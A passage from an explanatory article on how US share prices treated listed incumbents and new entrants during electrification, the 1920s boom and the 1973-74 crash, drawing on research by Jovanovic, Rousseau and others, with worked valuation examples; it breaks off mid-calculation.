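# How stock markets priced incumbents and entrants during electrification, the computer revolution and the dot-com boom, and what that says about AI

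## What it means for a stock market to price a new technology

A new technology changes share prices when investors revise what they expect firms to earn from it or lose to it. Most inventions affect a few industries, but some, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, changed almost all of them. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. The arrival of one can lower the value of incumbents, the firms already listed on the stock market, while it makes the country richer, because the firms that go on to exploit it may still be private or may not yet exist. Firms that list afterwards are called entrants. US share-price records go back far enough to compare the two groups during electrification, from the 1890s to about 1930, the spread of computers from the early 1970s, and the dot-com boom in internet shares in the late 1990s.

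### Which technologies count, and when they arrive

By the usual definition, from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, a general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes it easier to invent other products and processes. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, measured electricity and computers against all three properties. Electricity spread more evenly. Manufacturing sectors adopted it at much the same time, whereas a few sectors already had more than 5% of their capital in computers and software by 1975 and others did not adopt them in earnest until after 1985. Computers improved far more. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, and computing about ten thousand times cheaper after 1960. Patents per person surged in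 both periods, between 1900 and 1930 and again after 1977. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each of these properties to some degree, so borderline cases are open to argument.

It is harder to say when a new technology arrived. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, and a large central power station was running in New York by 1882, but the first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up only in 1894. Mainframe computers predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election, nineteen years before Intel produced the 4004, an early microprocessor (a computer's processing unit on a single chip).

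Jovanovic and Rousseau used a rule instead of choosing among such events. An era begins when the technology reaches 1% diffusion in the median sector, ranked by use. For electricity, they measured the share of horsepower that electric motors supplied in each of 15 manufacturing sectors. They drew a straight line between the figures for 1890 and 1900, which put the start at 1894. For computers, they measured the share of computer equipment and software in the capital stock of 62 sectors, which put the start at 1971. An era ends when adoption levels off, around 1929 or 1930 for electricity. Computer adoption was still rising when their data stopped in the early 2000s.

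They defend 1% only as a common threshold, not as the right one, and even calling it common is generous, since 1% of a sector's horsepower and 1% of its capital are different quantities. A larger problem for studying share prices is that the rule is based on when a technology came into use, while prices respond to news. Investors could read about Edison's bulb fifteen years before 1894. The two dates are a reasonable guide to where to look in the price record, but they don't show when investors should have reacted.

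### Why a share price moves

A share entitles its owner to part of a firm's future profits. Its price should therefore equal the profits investors expect, marked down for delay and for risk, or what Cochrane (2011), in *Discount Rates*, calls expected discounted cash flows. The discount rate is the yearly rate of that markdown. If investors expect a firm to earn the same profit D every year for ever, and to pay all of it out, the price is

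P = D / r

where r is the discount rate. A profit of 5 a year at a discount rate of 5% gives a price of 100.

Suppose the price drops to 70. Investors may have cut the annual profit they expect from 5 to 3.5. They may still expect 5 but demand a return of a little over 7%. Or they may expect 5 a year for 25 years and nothing after that, because a rival with better technology will have taken the business. At a discount rate of 5%, that stream is worth just over 70. In this last case, if investors are right, the shares fall 25 years before the profits do. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, use this kind of foresight to explain why US shares fell in 1973-74.

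Economists disagree about whether profits or discount rates do more to move the market as a whole. Cochrane compared US dividend yields (dividends divided by price) with later dividend growth and returns, using data from 1947 to 2009. High prices relative to dividends preceded low returns rather than faster dividend growth, and this relationship was strong enough to account for all the variation in the yield, which points to discount rates. By contrast, Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2024), in *There Is No Excess Volatility Puzzle*, can account for prices and dividends from 1929 to 2023 with changes in expected dividends alone, given certain assumptions, including one about the news that investors receive. In *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices* (2026), they attribute the disagreement to different forecasts of long-run returns.

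Some of the disagreement is also about time horizon. Cochrane (2015), in *The sources of stock market fluctuations*, attributes all the variance of price-dividend ratios to discount rates, but attributes half the variance of one-year returns and all long-run variation in prices to cash flows. The horizon matters for technologies that take decades to spread, because a two-year crash could come from either discount rates or cash flows, while the value of a group of firms fifty years later depends mostly on what they earned.

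Risk affects share prices through the discount rate. An investor who holds many shares loses little from a mishap at one firm but can lose a lot from a shock that hits all of them at once, and so wants a higher return on shares exposed to such shocks. Beta measures this exposure by how strongly a share moves with a benchmark portfolio, often the whole market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to move 1.5% when the benchmark moves 1%. New technologies can change this kind of risk, and *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2005) bases its account of boom and bust on a risk that investors can diversify away only while the technology remains small. Beta is an imperfect measure, though. Economists once used it alone to explain differences in return between shares, in the capital asset pricing model, but that model has been replaced by what Cochrane calls a "zoo of new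 factors".

Two further ratios compare a firm's price with what it owns. Tobin's q, named after the economist James Tobin, is the market value of firms divided by the cost of replacing their physical assets. If the firm in the example has no debt, and its buildings and machines would cost 80 to replace, its q is 1.25 at a price of 100 and about 0.88 at a price of 70. A value below one means that investors value the whole firm at less than the cost of replacing its physical assets, which may well happen if those assets suit a technology that is becoming obsolete. The market-to-book ratio is a firm's market value divided by the accounting value of its equity. Accounting value excludes much of what a young software firm spends on ideas and people, so a ratio of 10 could reflect large expected profits, assets missing from the books, a low discount rate or overpricing, and the ratio alone is not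 enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Firms outside the market total

Market capitalisation is the value of all a firm's shares, or of all listed shares together, and economists often state the total as a share of GDP. A firm enters the total only when it lists, which means that an exchange begins to quote its shares, usually through an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. Until then the firm may be very valuable, but the total does not directly include it. Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, points out that inventions such as computers tend to come from small private companies, and add nothing to the market until those companies go public or a listed firm buys them. Microsoft, for example, began in 1975 and listed in 1986. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, add that the innovation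 may at first reduce the market's value, because some listed firms, usually large or old ones, keep using the technology it replaces.

In a hypothetical economy, listed firms are worth 100 and private firms are worth nothing. When news of a technology arrives, investors mark the listed firms down to 70, and a group of private firms that will exploit the technology becomes worth 50. Some years later the private firms list, still worth 50.

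| | Before the news | After the news | After the entrants list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Entrants | 0 | 50 (private) | 50 (listed) |
| Business wealth | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Market capitalisation | 100 | 70 | 120 |
| Share-price index | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The news raises business wealth by 20 and lowers the measured market by 30. Anyone who watches only market capitalisation sees a crash and then a boom of more than 70%, although business wealth does not change during the boom. The gain goes to the entrants' owners, so a shareholder who holds only incumbents loses 30% and recovers nothing when the entrants list.

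An accounting identity keeps track of these movements:

change in market capitalisation = revaluation of firms already listed + new listings − departures

In the example, the arrival of the news contributes −30 through revaluation, and the later listings contribute +50. The identity holds whatever the reason for a price change. Kuvshinov and Zimmermann (2020), in *The Big Bang*, use a fuller version that also counts share sales by listed firms with new listings, and share buybacks with departures. In either version, when a private buyer takes over a listed firm for cash, the total falls by the firm's full value, though no wealth has disappeared. A firm that fails has usually fallen close to zero before it leaves, so its loss is counted under revaluation.

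Kuvshinov and Zimmermann applied this split to 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016. Before 1914 real market capitalisation grew by about 4.5% a year, and net issuance (new listings and share sales, minus delistings and buybacks) supplied 3.8 points of that. Between 1914 and 1985 issuance more than accounted for the growth, since real share prices fell slightly on average. After 1985 price gains supplied more than issuance, about 3.7 points a year compared with 2.2. For most of the period, stock markets grew mainly because firms joined them or sold new shares, so a history of share prices would miss most of that growth.

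The bottom row of the table shows why. A share-price index tracks the value of the shares already in it. Its compilers add up the member firms' market value and divide the total by a scaling number called the divisor. Under the rules in S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology*, the company changes the divisor whenever it adds or removes a stock, so that the change in membership doesn't move the index. In the example, the divisor rises from 1 to about 1.71 on the day the entrants join, since 120 divided by 1.71 is about 70. The rule suits the index's purpose, because holders of the old shares gained nothing that day. But it also means that the index includes entrants' gains and losses after they join, and not the value they had already reached by then.

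The gap between the two measures is informative in itself. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, calculate net share issuance as

(1 + c) / (1 + r) − 1

where c is the growth of market capitalisation and r here stands for the growth of the price index. With c at 20% and r at −30%, the example gives 71%, which is the entrants' 50 divided by the incumbents' 70. For the United States they found that capitalisation grew 5.49 times as much as the price index between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, or about 2.3% a year of new shares. Old firms issued some of those shares, so the figure is an upper limit on what entrants contributed. The relation has since changed direction. MSCI's *Every Share Counts* lists the United States among the countries where buybacks have exceeded new issuance.

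Changes in a database's coverage can also look like waves of new firms entering the market. The standard US share database, from the Center for Research in Security Prices in Chicago, held only New York Stock Exchange firms until 1962. It added the American Stock Exchange in July 1962 and Nasdaq, where many computer firms would later list, in July 1972. Bernstein and Arnott had to correct for the artificial jumps these additions caused. The second jump could easily be mistaken for a wave of new firms because it came a year after the start of the computer era.

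### What to ask of each episode

The question of whether investors saw a technology coming can be split into four narrower ones, the first of which is when incumbents' share prices fell. Jovanovic and Rousseau, summarising the theory, say that share prices should fall at first when a general-purpose technology arrives, at a speed that depends on how investors learn of it. A general rise in discount rates would also lower share prices, so it matters whether shares in the firms most exposed to the new technology fell furthest.

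The same theory predicts more entry, exit and mergers, and better results for young and small firms. Market capitalisation understates business wealth after incumbents' shares fall and before entrants list, a period that may last a decade or more.

A crash does not prove that the entrants were overpriced. Investors who pay $10 for a one-in-ten chance of $100 have paid a fair price, even though they lose everything nine times out of ten. Showing that a stock was mispriced requires evidence that its price was wrong given what investors could have known at the time.

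Finding out which firms kept the value of a new technology requires comparing whole listing cohorts, meaning all the firms that joined the market in the same period, including those that later failed. Looking only at the famous survivors overstates how well firms did. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2001), in *Vintage Organization Capital*, call these cohorts vintages and count more than a hundred of them among US listed firms. A cohort is still a rough stand-in for the firms that brought in a technology. Procter & Gamble, a soap maker, listed in 1929 and so counts as an entrant of the electrical era, although it was founded in 1837, almost sixty years before the Niagara plant.

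## Electrification, 1890s to 1930: entry without an early crash

US share prices did not collapse when electricity arrived. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the inflation-adjusted index of US shares from 1890 onwards with the same index from 1970 onwards. The index dropped suddenly in 1973-74, but there was no equivalent drop in the early 1890s, although a banking panic in 1893 caused a smaller fall. This fits poorly with the theory that a general-purpose technology lowers the value of incumbents when it arrives, at least with the versions in which the news comes as a surprise.

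### Why prices may not have fallen

Jovanovic and Rousseau's simplest explanation for the lack of an early fall is that the market was thin and unrepresentative, with railways taking up much of its value. By Jovanovic's figures, market capitalisation relative to national output in 1885 was about a twelfth of its 1998 level, and a broad market in industrial shares took shape only during the First World War and the 1920s. Electricity threatened steam engines in factories, but few manufacturers had listed shares, so even an investor who foresaw this in 1894 would have had little to sell. This explanation has good support. If the vulnerable firms were mostly private, the lack of a fall is no evidence that investors missed the news or that they judged it harmless.

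Investors may also have learned of electricity's potential gradually, or foreseen it early. Neither the opening of Edison's New York power station in 1882 nor the start of the Niagara plant in 1894 proved by itself that electricity would work well everywhere. Jovanovic and Rousseau's evidence from interest rates is mixed. The gap between yields on commercial paper (short-term company debt) and on government bonds widened between 1894 and 1907 and then narrowed, as it would if investors were gradually learning what electricity could do. But there was also a banking panic in 1907, which would have widened the gap anyway. If people had foreseen the boom well before 1894, real interest rates should have been high before that date, because households would have wanted to spend some of their future income early. Real rates on commercial paper averaged 7.8% from 1870 to 1893, against 2.6% from 1894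 to 1930, but Jovanovic and Rousseau attribute this mainly to an undeveloped financial system. Early foresight is also hard to test because their share prices start in 1885, six years after Edison's bulb, and would miss any fall before then.

A third possibility, from a model by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, is that old capital kept its value because firms needed it to produce new capital. New England textile mills give some support to a weaker claim, that old machinery could be used with the new power source, which would also help a mill keep its value. Around 1900 many of these mills replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts that drove the looms. Factories built around a separate motor for each machine spread widely only after 1915.

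A delay of that length makes the early fall in price smaller but does not eliminate it. At the 7.8% real rate of the years before 1894, a firm certain to lose all its profits in 1915 should still have lost about a fifth of its value in 1894. Slow obsolescence can therefore explain a small early fall, but it can explain the absence of one only in combination with one of the other explanations.

Jovanovic and Rousseau also looked for losses at individual firms, using the 56 that had continuous prices from 1894 to 1899:

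ln(P₁₈₉₉ / P₁₈₉₄) = 2.111 − 0.129 A − 2.307 S + 0.213 A·S

Here P is the share price, A is the number of years since the firm listed, and S is the new technology's share in the firm's sector. The last coefficient should be negative if electricity hurt old firms in exposed sectors most. It is positive, but none of the four coefficients is statistically significant, and the equation accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in price changes.

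A sample this small could easily have missed a large effect. Taken at face value, the coefficient on S implies that a newly listed firm's share price was about a fifth lower when electrification was ten percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published t-statistic, runs from a price about half as high to one about a third higher. The sample also leaves out every firm that failed or was absorbed in a merger before 1899, and electricity may have hurt those firms most.

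### The wave of new listings

The entry that the theory predicts is much easier to find. To cover the years before the modern share database begins, Jovanovic and Rousseau collected the year-end price of every common stock on the New York Stock Exchange, back to 1885, from newspapers and financial weeklies. Newly listed firms' share of the market's total value surged between 1895 and 1929, and did not surge again until after 1977.

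Jovanovic and Rousseau then divided this figure by investment as a share of the country's capital stock. A ratio above one means that entrants were adding to the stock market faster than investment was adding to the economy's capital. The ratio peaked at 6.7 in 1896 and was generally highest in the early years of electrification. They infer from this that electricity favoured firms that had not invested in steam, since incumbents' costs of adapting would have been greatest in those years.

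The 1890s peak partly reflects how small the market was. As Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge, a few new listings made up a large percentage of its value. Their paper *Why Wait?* counts 112 new listings in the 1890s, or about eleven a year, followed by 112 in the 1900s, 214 in the 1910s, 545 in the 1920s and 231 in the 1930s.

Many of those firms were also older than their listing dates suggest. Industrial companies merged on a large scale around 1900, and when private manufacturers combined and listed the merged company, old factories entered the stock market under a new name. Economic historians have long argued over how far the mergers caused the growth in share trading, which is the subject of Smiley's *The Expansion of the New York Securities Market at the Turn of the Century* (2012). Across 15 manufacturing sectors, Jovanovic and Rousseau found a positive relationship between listings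 from 1890 to 1930 and electrification by 1929, but it was far from significant and explained 3% of the variation. The theory therefore fits the timing of new listings better than it fits the pattern across industries.

Some of the best-known cases fit loosely too:

| Firm | Founded | First major innovation | Listed | Years from founding to listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 1878 | Light bulb patent, 1880 | 1892 | 14 |
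| AT&T | 1885 | New York to Chicago telephone line, 1892 | 1901 | 16 |
| General Motors | 1908 | Electric self-starter, 1912 | 1917 | 9 |
| Detroit Edison | 1886 | Sixfold increase in generating capacity, 1904 | 1909 | 23 |
| Pacific Gas & Electric | 1879 | Early electric utility, 1879 | 1919 | 40 |

General Electric made up more than 2% of the market's value by 1910, AT&T 4.6% by 1928 and General Motors over 4% by 1931, fourteen years after it listed. Jovanovic and Rousseau call General Electric an early entrant of the electrical era, but it was formed by merging Edison's company with a rival, and it listed two years before their starting date of 1894. AT&T sold telephone calls, and General Motors depended on the internal combustion engine, which may itself be a general-purpose technology. The two firms in the table that sold electricity took 23 and 40 years to list.

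### Why firms might list young

Firms that listed at the end of the nineteenth century were about as young as those that listed in the 1990s, and firms that listed in the middle of the twentieth century were much older. *Why Wait?* accounts for this with a model of a firm that must decide when to stop learning and commit itself. Once the firm invests, its yearly output is

y = A − (θ − x)²

where A is the quality of its technology, x is a choice that it cannot later undo, such as a product design, and θ is the best value of x, which it doesn't know. While it is private, the firm receives noisy signals about θ, and its uncertainty, σₜ², shrinks. When it lists, it pays k to build capacity. At that moment the project is worth

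(A − σₜ²) / r − k

where r is the discount rate. Waiting a year improves the choice of x but puts off the revenue by a year. The firm lists when the gain from a little more learning no longer covers the profit it gives up, plus the cost of collecting the signals. A better technology raises the forgone profit and so brings the listing forward.

If the discount rate is 5%, the initial uncertainty is 1, the variance of the noise in the signals is 20, and learning and capacity cost nothing, a firm whose technology has quality A = 1 waits about twelve years to list, while a firm with A = 1.5 waits about four. But new technologies are also unfamiliar. If the initial uncertainty is 1.5 for the better firm, it waits eleven years, almost as long as the other firm. The theory therefore predicts young listings only if a new technology's quality outweighs its unfamiliarity. Jovanovic and Rousseau accept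 that uncertainty was probably high in 1890.

Evidence on firms' ages is thin for the 1890s, the decade where it matters most. The data include founding dates for 41 of the 112 firms that listed in that decade, incorporation dates for 52 and dates of a first innovation for 5. Incorporation dates can also mislead in a period of mergers. General Electric incorporated and listed in 1892, so it looks new by that measure, but its business went back to 1878.

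A harder problem for the theory is that the age of newly listed firms rose during the 1920s, amid a share boom and a wave of listings, but fell during the 1990s. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2007), in *IPOs in the 20s*, rule out a decline in the financial system as the reason, because the money supply and the stock market were both growing relative to output. They suggest instead that electrical-era technology was fixed in a firm's buildings and machines at its founding. A company that built a factory around its own generator could not easily switch to central-station power later, so each generation of firms kept the quality it started with, and later generations were better.

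In this model, quality multiplies the value of what a firm learns before listing, so better firms wait longer. With the example numbers (a 5% interest rate and a cost of 0.8 a year relative to the rate of learning), a firm of quality 1 waits four years and a firm of quality 1.2 waits nearly seven. In *Why Wait?*, better firms list sooner because quality adds to profit instead. Nobody has directly tested the assumption behind this difference, and Jovanovic and Rousseau call their explanations speculative until someone does.

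Interest rates are a rival explanation that does not require differences in technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004), in *Interest Rates and Initial Public Offerings*, argue that firms delay listing when rates are low because the earnings they give up by waiting matter less. Real rates averaged slightly below zero from 1931 to 1970, which fits the old age at which mid-century entrants listed. This explanation is less useful for the 1920s, when consumer prices were fairly stable and real rates were clearly positive.

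If new firms were taking over, the largest firms should also have become younger. Jovanovic and Rousseau tracked the average age of the biggest companies, taking enough of them to make up 5% or 10% of GDP. When the same firms stay on top, the average rises by one year every year. It stayed flat or fell during parts of the electrical era, as newer firms replaced older ones. In 1920, General Motors and Texaco joined the group and Pullman, which made railway sleeping cars, left it. Yet over the first thirty years of the data, from 1885, the average age since incorporation rose by more than a year per year, as older firms replaced younger ones. Small firms outgrew large ones by about 7.5% a year between 1885 and 2001, but the gap was no wider during electrification than at other times, which Jovanovic and Rousseau find puzzling. They judge the evidence mixed but positive overall, which seems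 a little generous for the years before 1915.

### A check from Berlin

Historians know more about new listings in Berlin. In *The Berlin Stock Exchange in Imperial Germany*, Lehmann-Hasemeyer and Streb (2016) matched all 474 German firms that first went public there between 1892 and 1913 to patent records. About 41% received a patent before listing or within five years after. Machine-building and metalworking firms dominated this group, and their patents became more frequent after they listed.

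The study separates firms by when they received their patents. "Innovative startups" received at least ten times as many patents in the five years after listing as in all the years before. "Buddenbrooks", named after the declining merchant family in Thomas Mann's novel, had the opposite record. The comparison shows whether investors at the time could distinguish firms that had yet to produce most of their inventions from firms that already had.

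It seems they could, to some extent. A jump in price on the first day of trading is the usual sign that a bank sold new shares too cheaply. In Berlin in this period, the jump averaged about 5%. For innovative startups it was about two percentage points smaller than for firms without patents, after allowing for industry, year, size, age and the bank's reputation. Their first trading price was also higher, by about 20% of the shares' face value. For Buddenbrooks, both differences were smaller and not statistically significant. None of the groups did worse than the market index over the following five years, so investors don't appear to have overpaid.

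Lehmann-Hasemeyer and Streb estimate their margins of error from only six industry groups, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. High share prices may also have caused some of the later patents, rather than reflecting investors' foresight, because a startup that sold its shares at a high price had more money for research. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that investors in the 1890s were unable to value electrical and chemical technology. New York's narrow range of listed firms is therefore a more likely reason for its quiet prices. The result covers only entrants, so it does not show whether incumbents lost value in Berlin.

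### The boom and crash of the 1920s

By the late 1920s New York had the broad stock market it had lacked in 1894, and nearly 70% of American households had electricity. Jovanovic describes the decade's entrants as a second wave that sold goods for newly electrified homes and factories. Share prices rose roughly in line with dividends until the middle of 1927, then rose much faster than dividends until September 1929.

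The economist Irving Fisher thought much of the rise was justified. As evidence of invention, *The stock market crash* (1930) cites a report from the head of the US Patent Office that the previous ten years had produced more patents than the century after 1789. Patent counts are weak evidence, because most patents are worth little and the economy had grown enormously since then.

In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, Nicholas (2008) tested a version of Fisher's argument by estimating how the market valued companies' patentable assets between 1910 and 1939. Investors valued this knowledge capital much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they responded to the quality of inventions. Innovation was an important cause of the late-1920s rise in stock prices. The crash did not significantly lower the value of knowledge capital relative to physical capital. If a craze for new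 technology had been the main error, patents should have lost more of their value than factories did. Investors may still have overvalued both kinds of capital, so these results do not establish that 1929 prices were right.

The innovators in this boom were often incumbents. Nicholas (2004), in *Why Schumpeter was Right*, found that industrial firms with strong market positions innovated extensively, even though they abused their market power. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found that companies that invested in scientific research in the 1920s and 1930s had high market valuations, especially large companies in concentrated industries. But through the 1920s, according to Lamoreaux, Sokoloff and Sutthiphisal, smaller firms that raised their money locally, mostly around the Great Lakes, contributed about as much to technological change as large firms with research laboratories and access to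 the share market. Much of the value of these smaller firms would have been missing from any stock index.

Jovanovic reaches a conclusion close to Nicholas's after grouping firms by when they listed. With hindsight, New York Stock Exchange firms were somewhat overvalued in the 1920s, but the excess was concentrated in what was then the old economy. Most of the decade's entrants survived, and the wave of listings was not followed by a matching wave of exits in the 1930s. As a group, these entrants led the recovery of small firms' shares and were still worth a great deal decades later.

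Two things complicate this finding. First, small firms' shares fell two or three times as sharply as large firms' in the crash, so an investor who bought entrants in 1929 would have waited a long time to be proved right. Second, "old economy" here means firms that listed before the 1920s. That would include General Electric and AT&T, the early leaders in electrical technology, so overvaluation of older listings does not necessarily mean overvaluation of older technology.

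Other evidence supports the traditional view that speculation drove the last part of the boom. Tests on a century of share prices and dividends usually find no bubbles, but *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?* (Rappoport and White, 1991) examines the interest rates that lenders charged on loans secured by shares, and finds that these behaved as they would if lenders feared a bubble might burst. *The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s* tests the old story that inexperienced investors piled into a set of favourite stocks, and reports that share returns moved together more than the firms' shared prospects could explain. Both results are compatible with Nicholas's, because good inventions may have started a rise that borrowed money then carried too far.

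The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), whose shares Americans called simply "Radio", was the most famous favourite. Sales of radio equipment rose from $60 million in 1922 to $843 million in 1929, according to The Bubble Blog's *RCA's Radiant Rise and Radio Ruin*. John Kenneth Galbraith's history of the crash records that RCA's shares rose from 85 to 420 during 1928, although the company had never paid a dividend. By 1932 they had lost more than 95% of their peak value, compared with a little under 90% for the Dow Jones index of leading industrial shares. The value of a firm that pays no dividends depends on earnings expected much later, so its price should fall further than average when expectations worsen or discount rates rise. RCA's collapse alone therefore doesn't show how much of the 1929 price was a mistake. RCA also doesn't fit neatly as either an entrant or an incumbent, because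 General Electric set it up in 1919 and remained a large shareholder throughout the boom.

Electric utilities went through a different kind of collapse, one that came largely from how they raised money. In the 1920s promoters put together holding companies, whose main assets were shares in other companies, often in several layers. Imagine power stations worth 100, which an operating company finances with 50 of bonds and 50 of shares. A holding company buys all those shares with 25 of its own bonds and 25 of its own shares, and a second holding company buys the first in the same way. When the power stations lose a tenth of their value, the bonds at every level still have to be repaid in full, so the whole loss falls on the shares:

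| Value of shares in | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | 50 | 40 | −20% |
| First holding company | 25 | 15 | −40% |
| Second holding company | 12.5 | 2.5 | −80% |

Utility shares fell by well over four-fifths between 1929 and 1932, about as much as industrial shares. Middle West Utilities, the main holding company of Edison's former secretary Samuel Insull, went into receivership in 1932, and Congress restricted holding-company pyramids in 1935. Because these companies had borrowed heavily, shares at the top of a pyramid could lose nearly all their value after a modest fall in what investors thought the power stations were worth, so their fall is a poor measure of how far investors had misjudged electricity itself.

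## The fall of 1973-74 as a response to the microprocessor

Share prices fell suddenly in the 1970s, as they had not in the 1890s. By the end of 1974 the US stock market had lost more than half its value relative to GDP, and it did not recover until the mid-1980s. Intel had begun to advertise its first microprocessor in late 1971. According to the good-news hypothesis, the microprocessor led investors to realise that computers would make listed firms obsolete, so they marked down those firms' shares years before the firms that would profit from computers had listed. The crash would then have been a sign that the economy was about to become more productive.

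Greenwood and Jovanovic, who proposed this in 1999, dated the market's decline from the late 1960s. They left open whether investors had lost faith in the old technologies or expected computers to replace them. Hobijn and Jovanovic argued for the second explanation, because people know an old technology too well to be so badly disappointed by it. They dated the news about computers to 1973, built a model of how it would affect prices, and tested the idea on individual sectors.

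### How large the fall was

Published figures for the fall run from about 50% to a little over 60%, because economists use different measures and different years. Hobijn and Jovanovic take the value of all US corporate shares from the Federal Reserve's Flow of Funds accounts and divide it by GDP. Boldrin and Peralta-Alva (2009), in *What Happened to the U.S. Stock Market?*, divide the value of US corporations by their output. Others use the price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by annual profit per share.

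| Measure | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market capitalisation / GDP (Jovanovic) | 113% in 1968 | 45% in 1974 | 60% |
| Market capitalisation / GDP (Hobijn and Jovanovic) | above 100% in 1972 | 45% in 1974 | at least 55% |
| Price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500, an index of large firms (Jovanovic) | 19.5 in December 1972 | 7.5 two years later | 62% |
| Corporate market value / corporate output (Boldrin and Peralta-Alva) | start of 1973 | end of 1974 | 50% |

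The level of the ratio also depends on which shares it includes. Hobijn and Jovanovic's second series, from the Chicago share database, leaves out most over-the-counter shares, which dealers traded directly with one another. Those shares made up 45% of the market's value in 1948 and 17.5% in 1972.

The starting year matters for the good-news hypothesis because a decline that began in 1968 started before Intel had a microprocessor to sell. But the ratio was still above 100% in 1972, so at most 13 of the 68 percentage points it lost between 1968 and 1974 had gone by then.

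The fall was also international. Real share prices moved in much the same way in Canada and the three European countries that Hobijn and Jovanovic plot beside the United States. The exception was Japan, which they considered too small to change the overall picture. News about computers would have reached all these countries, but so would other shocks, including the rise in oil prices.

Boldrin and Peralta-Alva compare the market value of corporations with the cost of replacing their physical capital. Relative to corporate output, that cost was remarkably steady for more than fifty years, and its small movements were in the opposite direction to those of share prices. The crash therefore left Tobin's q, the ratio of market value to replacement cost, far below one from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Boldrin and Peralta-Alva leave this gap as an open puzzle. The good-news hypothesis would explain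 it by the obsolescence of existing capital.

### What the hypothesis assumes

The hypothesis works only if investors saw computers coming by 1973, incumbents were slow to use them, and takeovers were too weak to force these firms to change.

Hobijn and Jovanovic use the history of the microprocessor to support the date. Before 1971 computers were expensive and belonged to government agencies and some large companies, and users had to share time on them. Intel followed its first microprocessor, the 4004, with a second, the 8008, by August 1972. A French firm soon began selling a small general-purpose computer, the Micral, for under $2,000, and sold about two thousand over the next two years. By March 1974 a kit for another small computer cost as little as $440. These machines had no keyboard or screen. But chips were improving quickly and predictably, and Hobijn and Jovanovic think it should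 have been clear by early 1973 that the software would follow.

This shows what an alert investor could have known, but not what investors believed. Hobijn and Jovanovic draw on histories of computing rather than what investors wrote at the time. They report that the first American buyers of the 4004 were small, obscure firms, which surprised Intel's sales staff. If Intel's staff could not tell who would use the chip, shareholders were unlikely to have worked out which industries it would hurt. The S&P 500 still stood at 19.5 times earnings more than a year after Intel's first advertisement.

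Hobijn and Jovanovic accept that the news may have come in stages between 1968 and 1974. That is more believable than all of it arriving at once in 1973, but it makes the hypothesis harder to reject, because a fall at almost any point in those six years would fit.

Hobijn and Jovanovic expect incumbents to resist partly for technical reasons. New machines have to beat equipment that an old firm has already paid for, and its staff know the old methods. In 1972 large companies also lacked the programmers they would have needed to use a microprocessor well. Hobijn and Jovanovic put more weight on entrenched managers and employees, who have little reason to learn something new if their pay doesn't depend on performance.

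As a sign of how strong the resistance was, they cite an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang that each extra dollar of computers in a firm went with an extra $5 to $20 of market value. If computers were worth that much more than they cost, firms should have bought many more of them. But a firm that installs computers usually also pays for training, software and reorganisation, and investors may have been valuing those too.

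Hobijn and Jovanovic list several obstacles to takeovers, which in principle should overcome resistance by letting a buyer replace a badly run firm's managers, bring in computers and keep the gain. Insiders may have contracts that promise them more than they are worth, and the buyer has to pay them off. Small shareholders may refuse to sell for less than the shares will be worth after the takeover, which leaves the buyer with no profit. Hobijn and Jovanovic put the combined effect at about 40%, so a takeover had to raise a firm's value by that much before it could go ahead.

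This figure limits how much the assumption can explain. A firm that would be worth 100 under better managers is safe from a buyer as long as its own managers keep it above about 71, since 71 plus 40% is 100. Resistance that a new owner could have ended can therefore explain a fall of at most a little under 30%. For a fall of 60%, either the obstacles to takeover must have been much higher in the 1970s, or new owners could not have rescued the firms because the firms' machines and skills were out of date. Jovanovic points to financing as one thing that changed. Buyers could pay for large hostile takeovers only from about 1980, when they could sell high-yield "junk" bonds.

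### Apple trees and orange trees

In the model, shares are claims on fruit trees and the fruit provides the dividend. Hobijn and Jovanovic adapted it from one that Robert Lucas published in 1978. Listed firms are apple trees. The economy turns apples into juice, the only thing people consume, with the help of another input in fixed supply, which one can think of as labour. Before the news, everyone expects the trees to pay the same dividend D every year for ever. If b is what investors will pay now for a dollar due in a year, the trees are worth

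D + bD + b²D + … = D / (1 − b)

In year 0 people learn that orange trees, which stand for the entrants, will start to bear fruit in year T. Their shares start to trade only then. From year T oranges compete with apples, and the apple trees' dividend drops to a lower amount, D′. On the day of the news their price becomes

P = D (1 − b^T) / (1 − b) + m D′ b^T / (1 − b)

The part before the plus sign is the value of the T dividends that the apple trees will still pay in full, and the part after it is the value of the smaller dividends from year T onwards. People who expect to be richer from year T care less about a dollar that arrives then. The term m, which is below 1, accounts for this and has the same effect as a jump in the interest rate just before year T.

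Hobijn and Jovanovic don't rely on m to explain the crash, because real interest rates rose far too little in the 1970s and 1980s. Greenwood and Jovanovic's earlier model had also made predictions about interest rates that did not match the facts. Without m, only obsolescence remains, which is the drop from D to D′. In the published version, Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that new capital destroys old capital with a lag, but that the prospect of this destruction lowers the old capital's value right away.

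The extreme case is full obsolescence, where D′ is zero. People might want only one glass of juice each, for example, and want it to be pure orange. The apple trees are then worth (1 − b^T) / (1 − b) years of dividends. Hobijn and Jovanovic set b at 0.96, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 4%, and T at 12, which puts the entrants' arrival in 1985 if the news came in 1973. Before the news the trees are worth 1 / 0.04, or 25 years of dividends. Afterwards they are worth

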